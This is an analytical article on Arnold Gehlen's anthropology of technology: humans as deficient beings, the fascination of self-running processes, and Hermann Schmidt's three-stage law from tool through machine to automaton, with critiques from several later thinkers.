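# Arnold Gehlen on the Human Drive toward Automatism and Self-Regulating Machines

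## Gehlen's account of why humans make technology

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a German philosopher and sociologist, held that usefulness alone cannot explain why people make technology. He argued that self-running processes fascinate people because people are partly such processes themselves: the heart beats, the legs walk and the practised hand works without much thought. Over time, people have transferred more and more of their own activity to tools, then to powered machines and finally to automatons, which both power and control a task. This argument rests on a simpler one, that people need technology because the human body is poorly equipped by nature.

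Gehlen was a leading figure of philosophical anthropology, a German school that tried to explain what a human being is by combining biology and philosophy. He studied in Leipzig and Cologne and joined the Nazi Party in 1933. *Zucht und Leistung* (Klinger 1997) describes how his rise began that year, when he stood in for professors the regime had dismissed. In 1934 he took over the Leipzig chair of his teacher, the philosopher Hans Driesch. According to the publisher's biography in Gehlen's *Anthropologische und sozialpsychologische Untersuchungen*, he moved to Königsberg in 1938 and Vienna in 1940, and after the war took chairs of sociology in Speyer (1947) and Aachen (1962).

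Gehlen presented the thesis in four texts. He published a first version of his book on technology in 1949 and lectured to the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the German engineers' association, in 1953. He published the enlarged book, *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, in 1957, and Patricia Lipscomb translated it in 1980 as *Man in the Age of Technology*. He returned to the subject in a 1965 essay, "Anthropologische Ansicht der Technik" ("An Anthropological View of Technology"). The 1957 book was his best seller, with 15 editions and 106,000 copies up to the year of his death, according to Morat (2009) in *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik*. The argument about technology takes up the book's first chapter, which is sixteen pages long.

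### The deficient being

Gehlen holds that each animal species has organs and instincts suited to one kind of environment, but that humans are not suited to any. In his account, they have dull senses, no natural weapons, naked skin, a body that keeps an embryonic look, and instincts too unsure to settle what to do next. They therefore have to intelligently alter whatever conditions they find. Gehlen calls the human being the creature whose existence depends on action, by which he means changing the facts of the outside world.

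This picture is usually called *Mängelwesen*, the deficient being, and Gehlen had worked it out at length in *Der Mensch*, which first appeared in 1940 and reached its fifth edition in 1955. Johann Gottfried Herder had the idea in the eighteenth century. *Man as a deficient being*, an entry by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, credits Gehlen with being the first to put it at the centre of an account of human nature. The entry also describes an advantage of the deficiency. Because human senses and movements are not suited to any single task, people can use them for many, and they use them to adapt the environment to themselves.

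Gehlen also credits others with the next step, the argument that humans need technology because their bodies are deficient. He names the economist Werner Sombart, the physician Paul Alsberg and the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset.

### What technology does for the body

Gehlen's own contribution is to distinguish three ways in which technology helps people. Organ replacement (*Organersatz*) lets them do things their bodies cannot do at all. Weapons, among the oldest artefacts, replace missing claws, and Gehlen also includes fire, insofar as people used it for safety or warmth. Organ strengthening improves on what the body can already do. A stone in the hand hits far harder than a bare fist, and the hammer, the microscope and the telephone work on the same principle. Organ relief spares the body effort, as a wheeled cart does by making it unnecessary to drag a load. Gehlen sees this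 extending from sparing an organ to switching it off, and eventually to saving labour of every kind. An aircraft combines all three, since it replaces the wings humans never grew, outdoes anything that flies by nature, and carries its passengers over enormous distances without any exertion by them.

On Gehlen's account, a device need not look or work like an organ. Ernst Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), which founded the modern philosophy of technology, had explained tools as projections of the human body, modeled on it. Gehlen starts instead from the organs humans lack. He also points out that the oldest and most decisive inventions had no model in nature: making fire by drilling wood on wood, the bow and arrow, the knife, and above all the wheel. He writes that turning about an axle was so abstract an idea that the old civilizations of South America did without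 it, although they had complex states and highly developed religions.

The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch later made a similar point. In a passage that Fehrensen, Meutgens and Zivkovic quote in Liggieri and Tamborini's anthology *Organismus und Technik* (2021), he observes that a sewing machine does not sew as a hand does and that an aircraft is not an imitation of a bird. The three commentators present this as criticism of Gehlen, but then note that Gehlen too had gone beyond Kapp. In the 1965 essay, he describes the bow, the wheel, the trap and the knife as free constructions that came from experiment.

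Gehlen thinks technology does resemble its makers in that it is ingenious and improbable, and both furthers and destroys life. His book opens with the crudest flint hand-axe, which was both a usable tool and a deadly weapon, and he finds the same ambiguity in atomic energy. Thies quotes the passage in the philosophy magazine *der blaue reiter* and takes it to mean that every technology is morally neutral. Thies also presents Günther Anders's objection that the hydrogen bomb had no good use.

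### Is the human being really deficient?

The sociologist Otto Ullrich argued, as Liggieri and Tamborini's commentators report, that humans are specialists like other animals, and that their speciality is the brain. Their intelligence lets them strengthen their organs or do without them, so they are not deficient. On this view, people make technology because they are intelligent, not because they lack claws.

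Gehlen had in effect replied to Ullrich in 1957, years before Ullrich wrote. He conceded that human intellect ultimately remains a riddle, but thought it would be a complete one if it could not be considered together with humans' shortage of organs and instincts. Other animals have to adapt their bodies to their surroundings, but intellect frees humans from that pressure and lets them adapt their surroundings instead. Therefore, neither the shortage nor intelligence explains a flint axe on its own. A defenceless species without intelligence would die out, and an intelligent one with good claws would have less reason to make weapons.

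This is a fair reply to the charge that Gehlen forgot the brain. But "deficient" still rests on an organ-by-organ comparison with other animals, and the reply does not settle whether the missing organs or the technology came first. Ancestors who already fought with stones could have lost their large teeth without harm, and the loss would then be a result of technology, not its cause. The later steps of Gehlen's argument depend only on humans living by acting on their surroundings, which is also true if, as Ullrich holds, they are specialized in the brain.

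### From the organic to the inorganic

Gehlen observes that, over the course of history, people have gone beyond replacing the body and substituted the inorganic for the organic in general, in both materials and energy. He counts this among the most important results of all cultural history.

As late as the Middle Ages, people built their ships, bridges, carts and implements largely of wood, and burned wood for heat. Concrete, metal, coal, coke and synthetics have since replaced it. Steel cable replaced leather and hemp, gas and electric light replaced wax candles, aniline dyes replaced indigo and purple, and synthetic drugs replaced medicinal herbs. In 1957 people were already expecting the plastic car body. The final aim, in a phrase Gehlen takes from the sociologist Hans Freyer, is a material with desired properties. The chemist wants one substance that can be moulded and then hardens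 by itself, and another that stays mouldable at every temperature.

The record doesn't fit the formula neatly, because metal displaced not only wood but also, as Gehlen himself says, stone, which was never alive. The clearest trend is towards materials that people can shape as they please.

His case is stronger on energy. As long as wood was the main material and tame animals were a main source of power, the slow rate at which plants grew and animals bred limited material culture and ultimately population. The steam engine and the combustion engine removed this limit because they run on stocks of coal and oil in the ground. Gehlen grants that these stocks are the remains of past life, but the decisive change was that people no longer had to live within what grows back in a year. With hydroelectric and nuclear power, they no longer needed organic matter for energy.

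Gehlen looks for the reason behind the trend, which he calls rather mysterious, in *Creative Evolution* by the French philosopher Henri Bergson. Bergson held that the intellect can be judged only in connection with action, and that its purpose is to make things. Its proper object is solid, lifeless matter. It partly misses whatever flows and entirely misses what is alive in living things. Gehlen adds that mathematical concepts fit inorganic nature with astonishing accuracy, whereas people know hardly more about what life is than the first Greek philosophers did. Technology has therefore advanced in the inorganic realm, which people understand best.

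The remark about the Greeks was an exaggeration even then, four years after Watson and Crick had described the structure of DNA, and biologists have since learned to edit genes. But the argument requires only that people could calculate and build reliably with lifeless matter long before they could do so with living matter. Bergson's point then explains why technologists succeed more with lifeless matter than with living matter. It does not explain why they want to make technology, and Gehlen goes on to look for a motive in the fascination of self-moving processes.

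Gehlen gives a separate reason for the speed of modern technological development. Natural science, technology and industry now presuppose one another, so he considers it out of date to call technology "applied natural science". A physicist's problem partly defines the apparatus needed to solve it, and much of theoretical physics takes place in electronic computers. Large firms run their own research institutes. In the chemistry of medicines, Gehlen argues, it makes no sense to ask whether the foundation is the research, the firm that employs the researchers, or the firm's organization for production and sales.

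### The circle of action, and relief

Gehlen uses two further concepts to turn this account of needs into an account of drives. The first is the circle of action (*Handlungskreis*), a movement that a person plans and guides, corrects by the felt success or failure of the result, and finally turns into habit. For example, a new tenant with a stiff front door turns the key, feels it jam, pulls the door a little towards her and tries again until the bolt gives. She sees and feels the result of each attempt and adjusts the next one. A fortnight later, she pulls and turns in one movement while talking to a neighbour.

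Gehlen regards this circle as a defining feature of human beings. He extends it to speech, since speakers hear themselves as they talk. Because language carries all intellectual activity, he can agree with the control engineer Hermann Schmidt that every meaningful human expression has this form. It is harder to accept that the circle is unique to humans. *Il circolo dell'azione nella teoria antropologica di Arnold Gehlen* (2017) traces the idea to the neurophysiologist Viktor von Weizsäcker, who applied a similar concept to every biological act, and suggests that Gehlen may treat human difference as needing no explanation. A cat that misjudges a jump and corrects the next one seems to complete the same kind of circle. If so, the circle of action can help explain human technology, but it cannot by itself explain why humans make technology and cats do not.

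Gehlen uses the word relief (*Entlastung*) for whatever frees a person from effort, attention or need. When he sorts devices by what they do for the body, he applies the word only to those that save labour, such as the cart. In the broader sense, relief is a basic principle of human life, and tools in general provide it because they give a greater result for less exertion. Magic, which Gehlen treats as a technology of the supernatural, also provides relief because it frees people from their helplessness before nature.

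The third form of relief is habit. In Gehlen's view, both the toolmaker and the magician tend, without admitting it, towards a routine in which the effect becomes a matter of course. He takes the physiology from Richard Wagner, who worked on control processes in the body. Wagner wrote that the cerebral cortex frees itself from what has become probable, everyday and trivial, and so remains available for rarer and more sensational demands. The tenant can attend to her neighbour because she no longer has to think about the lock. Her movement has become an automatism, a process that runs by itself, without any machine being involved.

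Gehlen uses these two concepts to explain the development of technology as a whole, in which he sees a logic that people have followed consistently and without being aware of it. Nobody could deduce a particular invention from the concepts, and explaining how a motor works requires physics and engineering.

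## Why repeating and self-moving processes fascinate people

Relief explains why people keep a machine that saves them effort. Gehlen thinks it doesn't explain an older attraction to whatever repeats or moves by itself, which people feel whether or not the thing is useful to them. He calls this the pre-rational drive in technology, and argues for it in roughly seven steps over a few pages of the 1957 book.

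1. Humans live by acting, and a being that acts needs surroundings stable enough for its actions to work.
2. In a world that always changes, the most stability anyone can have is the regular return of the same thing, as with the seasons.
3. Before there was any science, people therefore saw the world, themselves included, as one great circular process that moved by itself and had a soul. They used magic to keep it regular.
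4. People cannot understand themselves directly. They do so by way of something that is not human.
5. People are themselves partly automatisms, in their heartbeat, their breathing, their walking and the repeated work of their hands.
6. Outer processes that repeat and run by themselves resemble this side of human nature, and so they evoke a response in people, which Gehlen calls resonance.
7. This response drove people to magic for many thousands of years, and only recently found its complete fulfilment in clocks, motors and rotating machines.

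Gehlen gives two reasons why regular processes fascinate people. They make the world safe to act in, and they resemble the people who watch them. Either reason could hold without the other. A farmer can depend on the seasons without feeling any likeness to them, and a child can enjoy a spinning top even though nothing depends on it.

### Magic as a technology

Gehlen calls magic "supernatural technology." As he describes it, the forces in the magician's world take effect by themselves once someone repeats the right formula exactly, rather than acting freely or capriciously. Magic is also meant to keep nature regular. When the usual rains or winds fail, the magician brings them back. Fertility magic supports the cycles in which plants and animals multiply, and it depends on exact dates, such as the start of tilling, sowing or harvest. Eclipses and deformed births are bad omens because they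 break the usual course of things, which people use magic to restore.

Rain and fertility magic show that people care a great deal about regularity in nature. But people who will starve without rain have a practical reason to want it on time, whether or not automatism fascinates them. Eclipses are better evidence, because they don't harm crops and people still tried to ward off whatever they thought an eclipse foretold. Even so, people may have feared eclipses only because they were rare and they could not explain them.

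It is also doubtful that the earliest people saw the world as an automatism. They left no written account of their beliefs, so scholars have to infer them from later evidence. Some magic looks more like persuasion than like operating a mechanism. Gehlen describes prehistoric people talking to clouds and winds as if these could hear, and a listener, unlike a mechanism, might refuse. When he calls the great automatism "ensouled", he combines the idea that the world runs of necessity with the idea that it can hear people.

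He sees the same combination in astrology, which he regards as a remnant of the old world view. He writes that countless businesspeople and politicians believe in the huge rotating automatism of the stars and in its power over individual lives. He gives no figures and appeals only to what astrologers see in their practice. He infers that the belief must lie very deep because it has survived every challenge from reason. A simpler explanation is that businesspeople and politicians make decisions with high stakes and uncertain results, so a forecast reassures them whatever its supposed mechanism. Tarot cards offer the same reassurance without any circular movement. Astrology therefore supports Gehlen's claim that people want a dependable world, but not his claim that circular movement attracts them.

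### Resonance and self-understanding

Gehlen connects the magician's world with the machine through a claim about self-knowledge. He argues that people find their own existence a riddle and cannot solve it by looking inward. Instead, they liken themselves to something nonhuman and then distinguish themselves from it. They have done this with gods and with the animal demons that many myths name as human ancestors, and for a long time they pictured the soul as a shadow, a reflection or blood. Gehlen had already made the general point in *Der Mensch*, in a sentence that Tramontana (2016) quotes in *Oggetti e disagio moderno della tecnica nell’antropologia filosofica di Arnold Gehlen* and takes as the basis for Gehlen's comparisons between humans and animals.

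People have also used machines to understand themselves. According to Liggieri and Tamborini, the organism was seen as clockwork around 1800, a steam engine around 1900 and a computer by the mid-twentieth century. In *So viel Seele war nie*, Thies adds that the brain was compared to a telephone exchange, and observes that people now humanize artificial intelligence while interpreting themselves as computers.

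This history supports the claim that self-understanding is indirect. It does not show that people build machines to understand themselves, because in each case the comparison came after the machine. People also do not seem to choose these models for their rhythm, since a telephone exchange has no regular beat. They seem to compare themselves with whichever machine is newest and most impressive.

Gehlen invokes resonance to explain why repeating processes impress people more than other things do. He likens it to an inner sense of one's own constitution that responds to anything similar in the outside world. The stars return with puzzling exactness, and nothing can distract animals from their habits. People notice these things, he argues, because their own hearts and lungs also keep going unprompted and their hands repeat the circle of action all day.

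Gehlen finds a trace of this in language. German speakers use *Gang* for a person's walk, the course of the stars and the running of a machine, and he insists that the comparison is not superficial. But it may be an ordinary metaphor. English speakers say that a clock runs, but they also say that a road runs, even though a road neither moves nor repeats.

### Cars and perpetual motion

Gehlen thinks that no psychologist who sees how cars fascinate young people can doubt that something more basic than practical interest is at work. He is probably right that few eighteen-year-olds want a car only to get to work. But a car also offers speed, status, privacy and an escape from one's parents. Drivers in 1957 also had to steer all the time, so their cars did not run by themselves. If self-movement were the attraction, riding a bus would appeal to young people almost as much. Thies suggests cycling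 as a better example, because cyclists give themselves up to the rhythm of the movement. Cyclists do enjoy this, but they produce the rhythm themselves by pedalling.

Gehlen's boldest example is the perpetual motion machine, a physically impossible device that would run forever without any further supply of energy. He thinks it would fascinate people more than any other machine because it would only repeat its own circular movement. He asserts that the countless people who worked on the problem over the centuries were all captivated by the idea of a clock that winds itself, and that none expected a practical result.

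Lohrmann (2006), in *Idee und Wirklichkeit des Perpetuum mobile im Mittelalter*, concludes instead that the threat of an energy shortage lay behind all the medieval efforts to develop perpetual motion machines. Lohrmann follows the idea from India, where the mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel driven by mercury around 1150, through Arabic manuscripts to western Europe. The Arabic authors placed their self-turning wheels among ordinary working machines and seem to have considered using them to raise water or drive mills. One manuscript includes a figure for how much water such a wheel would lift in a day. In Europe, the search coincided with a growing need for power that watermills could no longer meet everywhere. Konrad Gruter, a young German, experimented with such wheels at the papal court in Rome from 1393 to 1400 without success.

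Money was a motive too. From 1717, the Saxon clockmaker Johann Bessler, who called himself Orffyreus, exhibited a wheel at Weissenstein castle in Hesse that was twelve feet across and turned about once every two seconds. *Spin Doctors* (Turner and Schaffer, 2013) describes a cord around its axle for driving other machines and reports that the secret was said to be on sale for £20,000. *About Orffyreus' gift I have been keeping* (Kalka, 2025) attributes the general appeal of perpetual motion to the wish to escape drudgery and, at princely courts, to grow rich without the labour of production. Tsar Peter the Great had offered a prize for such a machine in 1713. According to Kalka, Bessler's helpers, among them a maid who earned two pennies an hour, secretly took turns cranking the wheel from the next room. Turner and Schaffer leave open how the trick worked.

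Gehlen was therefore wrong about what the inventors expected, but some of the same history supports him. Lohrmann cites a text of about 1395 by Jacques Legrand, who discussed the opinion that every lasting movement has a soul and concluded that a lasting movement made by human skill could have one too. This is very close to Gehlen's ensouled automatism. Turner and Schaffer add that many early eighteenth-century thinkers saw the universe as a perpetually moving engine, which led them to ask whether anyone could build a small one. Leibniz thought it possible. These thinkers took the heavens as a model for the machine, as Gehlen would expect.

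Bessler's wheel also drew many visitors, most of whom probably had no use for it. Repetition alone would not have drawn them, because they had seen wind and water turn large wheels all their lives. This wheel was remarkable because nobody could see what moved it. The visitors may have been fascinated by self-movement, or they may have felt the curiosity that any good conjuring trick arouses.

### Power, fascination and shame

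Gehlen accepts the popular explanation that technology comes from a desire for power over nature, but he considers it insufficient. Humans have to extend their power over nature in order to live, he writes, and for tens of thousands of years they made do with the imaginary power of magic because they had not found the way to real power. With the same blind energy, they also look for images of their own nature in the outside world and hand their own actions over to it. A desire for power explains why someone wants flour, but not why anyone would want the millstone to turn by itself, or would stop to watch it turn when there was no grain in it.

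The distinction is a good one, although the desire for relief from effort explains much of what the desire for power does not. Anyone tired of grinding will want the millstone to turn by itself. Only interest in the empty mill needs a further motive, such as fascination. Gehlen also argues that machine culture could not have spread so quickly from western Europe and America across the globe if people had only had rational motives for adopting it. This is weak evidence, because a state whose neighbours have railways and modern artillery has a strong rational motive to acquire them, and colonial powers imposed much of the rest.

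The philosopher Günther Anders described a very different feeling towards machines in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human Being", 1956), published a year before Gehlen's book. He argued that machines keep improving while the human body stays the same, and that human feelings cannot keep up either. In his view, this makes people ashamed of being slow, imperfect and mortal compared with their machines. He called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Thies contrasts the two books and judges that the enthusiasm of all age groups for new technical toys proves Gehlen right.

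Fascination and shame are compatible, because Anders is concerned with how well machines perform and Gehlen with how they resemble people. A weaver can love to watch a power loom and still feel slow beside it. Gehlen's account could also help explain the shame, since if people understand themselves by comparison with machines, some will find that they compare poorly.

Others shared Anders's unease. In 1957, the first German nuclear reactor went into operation near Munich, and Gehlen observed that people felt powerless before technology and feared that machines would replace them. Liggieri (2023), in *Between Technology and “Humans”*, reads the argument about resonance as an answer to this mood. He calls it a shrewd move by Gehlen to make automatism, which people feared in the 1950s, a human characteristic. On this view, technology becomes human, so people need not worry that they are becoming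 technological.

This explains well why engineers would have welcomed the argument, but the argument offers only limited reassurance. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job to a computer will not feel better for learning that her heartbeat is automatic too. If anything, the computer can replace her because its work resembles hers.

### Does resonance predict anything?

The word "resonance" comes from acoustics. A string vibrates in response to notes near its own pitch and hardly at all to others, so its response can be predicted. Gehlen's use of the term doesn't allow such predictions. A dripping tap can keep roughly the pace of a heartbeat, yet it irritates people enough to get them out of bed. The stars, one of his chief examples, take a day to come round, far longer than any rhythm of the heart, lungs or legs. Car alarms and assembly lines also repeat regularly, but few people find them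 enchanting. If likeness to the body can lead to fascination in one case and to boredom or irritation in another, the theory needs a further condition to distinguish them, and Gehlen does not supply one.

Gehlen's own account of habit makes this explanation harder to accept. If the brain stops attending to whatever has become routine, people should soon stop noticing a process that always repeats, as they stop hearing their own clock. Regularity may therefore reassure people, while something else, such as the lack of any visible cause, attracts them. Gehlen's remarks about the need for a stable world would still hold, but resonance would explain much less of the fascination than he claims.

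The narrower claim that people respond to outside rhythms with their own bodies has better support. They tap their feet to music and fall into step with one another. When psychologists ask people to tap along with a metronome, most tap slightly before each click, so they must be anticipating the beat. This responsiveness may help explain drumming and dancing, but it does not explain why people build machines, since some parrots also move in time to music and do not build them.

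Gehlen supports the larger claim only with anecdotes and his reading of myth and magic. To test it, experimenters would have to separate repetition from self-movement, which he does not distinguish. They could show people machines that do nothing useful, some regular and some irregular, some with a visible motor and some without, and record which ones people watch longest. If Gehlen is right about repetition, people should watch the regular machines longer even when they can see the motor.

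## The three stages from tool to automaton

Resonance, if it exists, would explain why people build self-moving things, but not why technology developed in the order it did. Gehlen describes that order with a law of three stages, from the tool through the powered machine to the automaton. He credits the law to the control engineer Hermann Schmidt and quotes it at length from a paper by Schmidt.

Schmidt was a physicist who chaired the VDI's committee for control engineering, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting machines. He presented his programme for the field to the VDI in 1941. GWS's *8. SynergyLab* (2026), the record of a seminar at a German cybernetics society, describes him as a little-remembered founder of cybernetics in Germany. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

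Schmidt also planned the VDI's special conference of March 1953 on how technology changes human beings, and Liggieri reports that Schmidt invited Gehlen to speak there. Schmidt's own paper for the conference treated technological development as a phase in the transformation of the human being. It appears in *Automat und Existenz*, a collection of Schmidt's writings that Klostermann published in 2025.

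### What the law states

At the stage of the tool, the worker supplies both the physical force and the mental effort. At the stage of the machine, technology supplies the force. At the stage of the automaton, technology makes the worker's mental effort unnecessary too, and the automaton achieves the purpose people have set without further effort from them. Schmidt concludes that technology reaches its "methodical completion" in automation, and he regards this as a decisive feature of the present age.

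He had worked out the main idea eleven years before the conference. von Herrmann, in *Einführung*, quotes an article of May 1942 in which Schmidt points out that a hammer serves to drive nails, but does not drive any unless someone contributes force, skill, attention and thought. An aircraft that steers and stabilizes itself, by contrast, completely fulfils the purpose of flying. Schmidt ranks devices by how much of their purpose they fulfil on their own. His hammer can be followed through all three stages:

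| Stage | How the nail goes in | Force | Skill, attention and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A carpenter swings a hammer | Carpenter | Carpenter |
| Machine | A carpenter aims and fires a compressed-air nail gun | Compressor | Carpenter |
| Automaton | A pallet-making machine places the boards, drives the nails and corrects its own errors | Machine | Machine |

Somebody still has to want pallets. Schmidt allows for this, since he writes only of purposes that people have set.

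The aircraft fits less well because flying had no tool stage. Nobody took off by muscle power alone until 1961, nearly fifty years after Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic stabilizer. The word "completely" was also too strong in 1942, when an automatic pilot could hold a course but could not choose a field to land in after an engine failure.

### From the outside of the person inward

Gehlen observes that what people hand over at each stage lies further inside the person. With tools, they strengthen, surpass or spare single organs. With power machines, they transfer the physical effort of humans and animals to inanimate nature. With automatons, they hand over the circle of action itself, including the conscious checking and correcting that used to be part of it. Gehlen also mentions electronic computers, which solved differential equations faster and better than people and were becoming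 a source of new mathematical knowledge.

Schmidt's version differs slightly, because he thinks a worker with a tool has not yet handed over anything, so his three stages contain only two transfers. Gehlen counts the tool as a transfer too, because a stone in the hand takes over the blow of the fist. His version explains more about tools, but "inward" is partly a figure of speech. Automatons also replace eyes and fingertips, which are on the surface of the body, after machines have replaced the muscles underneath. It would be more accurate to describe a movement from effort to judgement.

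Schmidt and Gehlen use the term objectification for this transfer, in which people move a performance out of themselves and into a thing that carries it on. Schmidt rejected the comparison with Kapp's similar-sounding theory that tools are projections of the body. In an undated manuscript that Liggieri quotes, he insists that "no organs are projected" and that objectification unfolds the basic human relation to nature. The pallet machine only has to act, register the result and act again, as the carpenter does, so it needs nothing that resembles an arm.

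Gehlen claims that objectification and relief are enough to describe the whole development of technology. Objectification of a task usually brings relief to the person who used to do it, as with the nail gun, but not always. Ulrich (1968), in *Stufung und Messung der Mechanisierung und Automatisierung*, compared the scales that engineers and economists used to grade automation. One of them, by E. R. F. W. Crossman, begins with a highly automated machine that a worker has to load and unload in a fixed order. The machine does most of the task, but the worker's part is as monotonous as any work by hand.

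Ropohl (2011), in *Allgemeine Technologie*, finds the same in factories generally. New production technology relieved workers physically but often worsened the psychological and social conditions of their work, especially on assembly lines and at partly automated machines. Gehlen could reply that the relief went to the buyers, who no longer had to make the product themselves. That may be true, but then objectifying a person's work need not relieve that person.

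### A process nobody planned

Schmidt and Gehlen deny that people chose this course. In the passages Gehlen quotes, Schmidt attributes the objectification of labour to an unconscious process in the whole species, whose motive comes from the "sensuous part" of human nature. He thinks any group of people would repeat the process under the same conditions. He also cites Walther Rathenau, the industrialist and later foreign minister, who wrote that mechanization had developed unintentionally and even unnoticed. Rathenau considered it an involuntary process of nature, however rational its parts were.

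"Drive" therefore refers to the whole development, not to single inventions. An engineer who designs a pump knows its purpose, but no engineer intended pumps, looms and calculating machines to all develop in the same direction over thousands of years.

However, a process that nobody planned doesn't have to come from a drive. People who cut across a lawn each want to save half a minute, but together they wear a path that none of them intended. In the same way, millions of people could have mechanized the world just by trying to save effort or money. Rathenau's remark fits this explanation as well as it fits Schmidt's.

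The claim that any group would repeat the process is easier to test, because the peoples of the Americas developed separately from those of Eurasia for more than ten thousand years. They invented farming and cities independently, which supports Schmidt's claim. But they did not build power machines, and Gehlen notes that the South American civilizations had no wheel. Schmidt could answer that conditions were different, since the Americas had no horses or oxen to pull a cart. But unless he says in advance which conditions matter, he could explain away any counterexample this way.

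Ropohl rejects the technocracy thesis, which treats technology as an autonomous power that follows its own laws and leaves people no room to plan. He calls this mystification and argues that people should in principle be able to master what they have made. Schmidt would have agreed with much of this. According to Liggieri, Schmidt wanted people to make "human history" out of technological events, so he must have thought that they could take charge of a process that began unconsciously.

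### Habermas's argument against Marcuse

Jürgen Habermas used Gehlen's idea in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968) to reject a political hope held by the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Marcuse thought modern science and technology were bound up with domination, and hoped that a free society would develop a different kind that treated nature as a partner. Habermas's reliance on Gehlen is surprising, since Schloßberger describes Gehlen as his primary opponent in philosophical anthropology, whose political conclusions were directly opposed to Habermas's aims.

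Habermas credits Gehlen with showing that technology is connected with the structure of purposive action, in which people choose means and correct them by their results. He writes that one can interpret the history of technology as though humans had projected the parts of this action onto devices one after another, first the movements of the hands and legs, then the body's energy, then the senses and finally the brain. Because technology follows the structure of work in this account, Habermas cannot see how people could give up their technology for a qualitatively different one as long as they have to work to live. He thinks people could still treat nature as a partner, but that this would be a form of interaction and not a new technology.

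Habermas leaves out the drive by writing "as though". He needs only the claim that technology replaces parts of purposive action. This is a good argument against anyone who hopes for a technology without control over nature, but it does not rule out more modest changes. Windmills and coal-fired power stations both supply force, and engineers can automate either. The sequence of stages does not determine which one a society builds, or who decides what the power is for.

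Agger defended Marcuse on other grounds, arguing that Marcuse's position reflected Marx's thinking, while Habermas's implied an un-Marxian reformism. Even if Agger is right, this does not settle whether a different technology is possible.

### Why three stages?

Habermas names four steps where Schmidt has three stages, and other writers counted more. In Ulrich's survey, Bright's scale has 17 levels, Crossman's 12, Auerhan's 11 and Hornauer's five. Ulrich tried to combine the scales and found that this usually worked only for about the first four steps: bare hands, hand tools, powered hand tools, and machines that hold and guide the tool. After that the scales diverged, because some authors graded the flow of materials, others the flow of information, and others the work that remained for people.

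A longer scale does not in itself refute the law. On Bright's scale, people supply the energy at levels 1 and 2 and control the work up to level 4, so the boundaries between Schmidt's stages come after levels 2 and 4. Schmidt's last stage covers the other 13 levels without distinguishing among them. These include machines that follow a fixed sequence, machines that measure parts and reject the faulty ones, and rockets that correct their own flight.

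The scale by G. H. and P. S. Amber helps explain why there are three stages. They start from the idea that any job requires energy to do the work and information to control it. Either a person or a machine can supply each, which gives four combinations. Three are Schmidt's stages. In the fourth, a person supplies the energy while a machine supplies the control.

The law omits devices that take over control while a person still supplies the force. On Jacquard's loom of 1804, punched cards selected the threads for the pattern while the weaver worked the loom with his own strength. A hunter who sets a snare bends the branch himself, and the snare then catches the animal without anyone watching. Limiting the stages to three assumes that people always hand over force before control.

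The number of stages also depends on how finely one divides what people contribute. In 1942 Schmidt had named four contributions: force, skill, attention and thought. Ulrich arrives at four main stages that correspond closely to these. Machines replace people first as a source of power, then in handling materials, then in measuring and switching, and finally in optimizing the process. The three-stage law combines the last three under "mental effort", which hides an important change, when machines took over the skilled handling of tools. Marx argued in *Capital* that the Industrial Revolution began with this change, and that the steam engine became important only afterwards. On the spinning jenny of the 1760s, the spinner still turned the wheel by hand, but the machine spun many threads at once.

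### Does the sequence support a drive?

The best reply to these exceptions is that the law ranks devices by how much of their purpose they fulfil, not by when they were invented. A machine that supplies both force and control therefore ranks above one that supplies only force. But this follows from the definition of the stages and would be true whatever motives people had. Schmidt also meant the ranking to be historical, and it holds as a rough trend, since industry mechanized force on a large scale in the nineteenth century and control mostly in the twentieth. A simple engineering explanation for this order is that automatic control is much more useful once there are powerful machines to control, and that cheap electrical measurement came late.

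*Technik*, an entry in an East German Marxist dictionary of 1979, gives the same three stages and describes the objectification of human functions, but it does not mention an inborn drive. At the machine stage, the worker becomes an appendage of the machine. At the automaton stage, he steps outside the work process, plans and controls it, and can develop his creative abilities. The entry attributes the direction of technology's social effects to the relations of production, meaning who owns the means of production and who works for whom, so the sequence is compatible with a theory of motives quite unlike Gehlen's.

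Ulrich gives a plainer motive, which is profit. In general, only profitability justifies automation, and relief from monotony is decisive only when monotony costs money, for instance because bored workers produce more scrap. Military needs are another motive. Von Herrmann suspects that new weapons were in the background of Schmidt's 1942 article, and an air force has good reasons to want a self-stabilizing aircraft whether or not anyone finds it fascinating.

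Nordsieck's scale, one of those in Ulrich's survey, gives Gehlen some support. It grades work by how far it can be mechanized. Work whose tasks change all the time ranks lowest, since no machine can take it over, and work with a fixed content, order, timing and rhythm ranks highest. Machines therefore take over what people already do as a routine, as Gehlen's account of habit would suggest. But in Nordsieck's scale the routine comes from the way a firm organizes the work, not from the human body.

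Machines that relieved nobody of work are better evidence for a drive. In 1738 Jacques de Vaucanson showed paying visitors in Paris a life-size figure that played the flute. Seven years later he built an automatic loom. His fascination with automata came first, and the useful machine followed. If many inventions had a similar history, Gehlen would have good evidence for the drive he describes. But that evidence would come from the biographies of inventors, not from the three stages, which rank devices only by how fully they serve a purpose.

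### Is automation the completion of technology?

In his 1965 essay, Gehlen argues that there can be no fourth stage because, once people have automated as much as possible, no area of human performance is left to objectify. This follows only if Schmidt's list of human contributions is complete and technology consists entirely of taking over human performances.

The list of three stages may not be complete. Auerhan's scale continues beyond machines that control themselves to systems that choose the best method when conditions change, and then to systems that also manage the economic side of production. If all of this counts as "mental effort", the last stage is so broad that reaching it is a poor measure of how far automation has gone. Ulrich thinks industry can approach full automation but never reach it, and he reports that speakers at automation conferences often proposed dropping the term.

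The claim that all technology takes over human performances is also doubtful. The East German dictionary entry describes a second route to technology, in which people turn natural forces and processes into technical ones. People could not take X-ray pictures or split uranium until they had devices for it. Inventions of this kind could continue even if no work remained to automate. Gehlen should have allowed for them, since his category of organ replacement covers things the human body could never do.

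Rapp and Schubbe, in *Philosophy of Technology*, classify Gehlen's theory as naturalism because it connects technology with the human bodily endowment. They consider this one legitimate view among several, since technology is also a rational procedure and a part of culture, and they doubt that it has a single essence. Gehlen could accept most of this, since he ties modern technology to science and industry, but he would have to give up the claim that objectification and relief are enough to describe technology's whole development. Schmidt's "methodical completion" would then apply only to single tasks. Once a machine supplies both the force and the control for driving nails, the carpenter has nothing more to hand over in that task, but people may still invent better ways to join wood.

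## Feedback in human action, in the body and in machines

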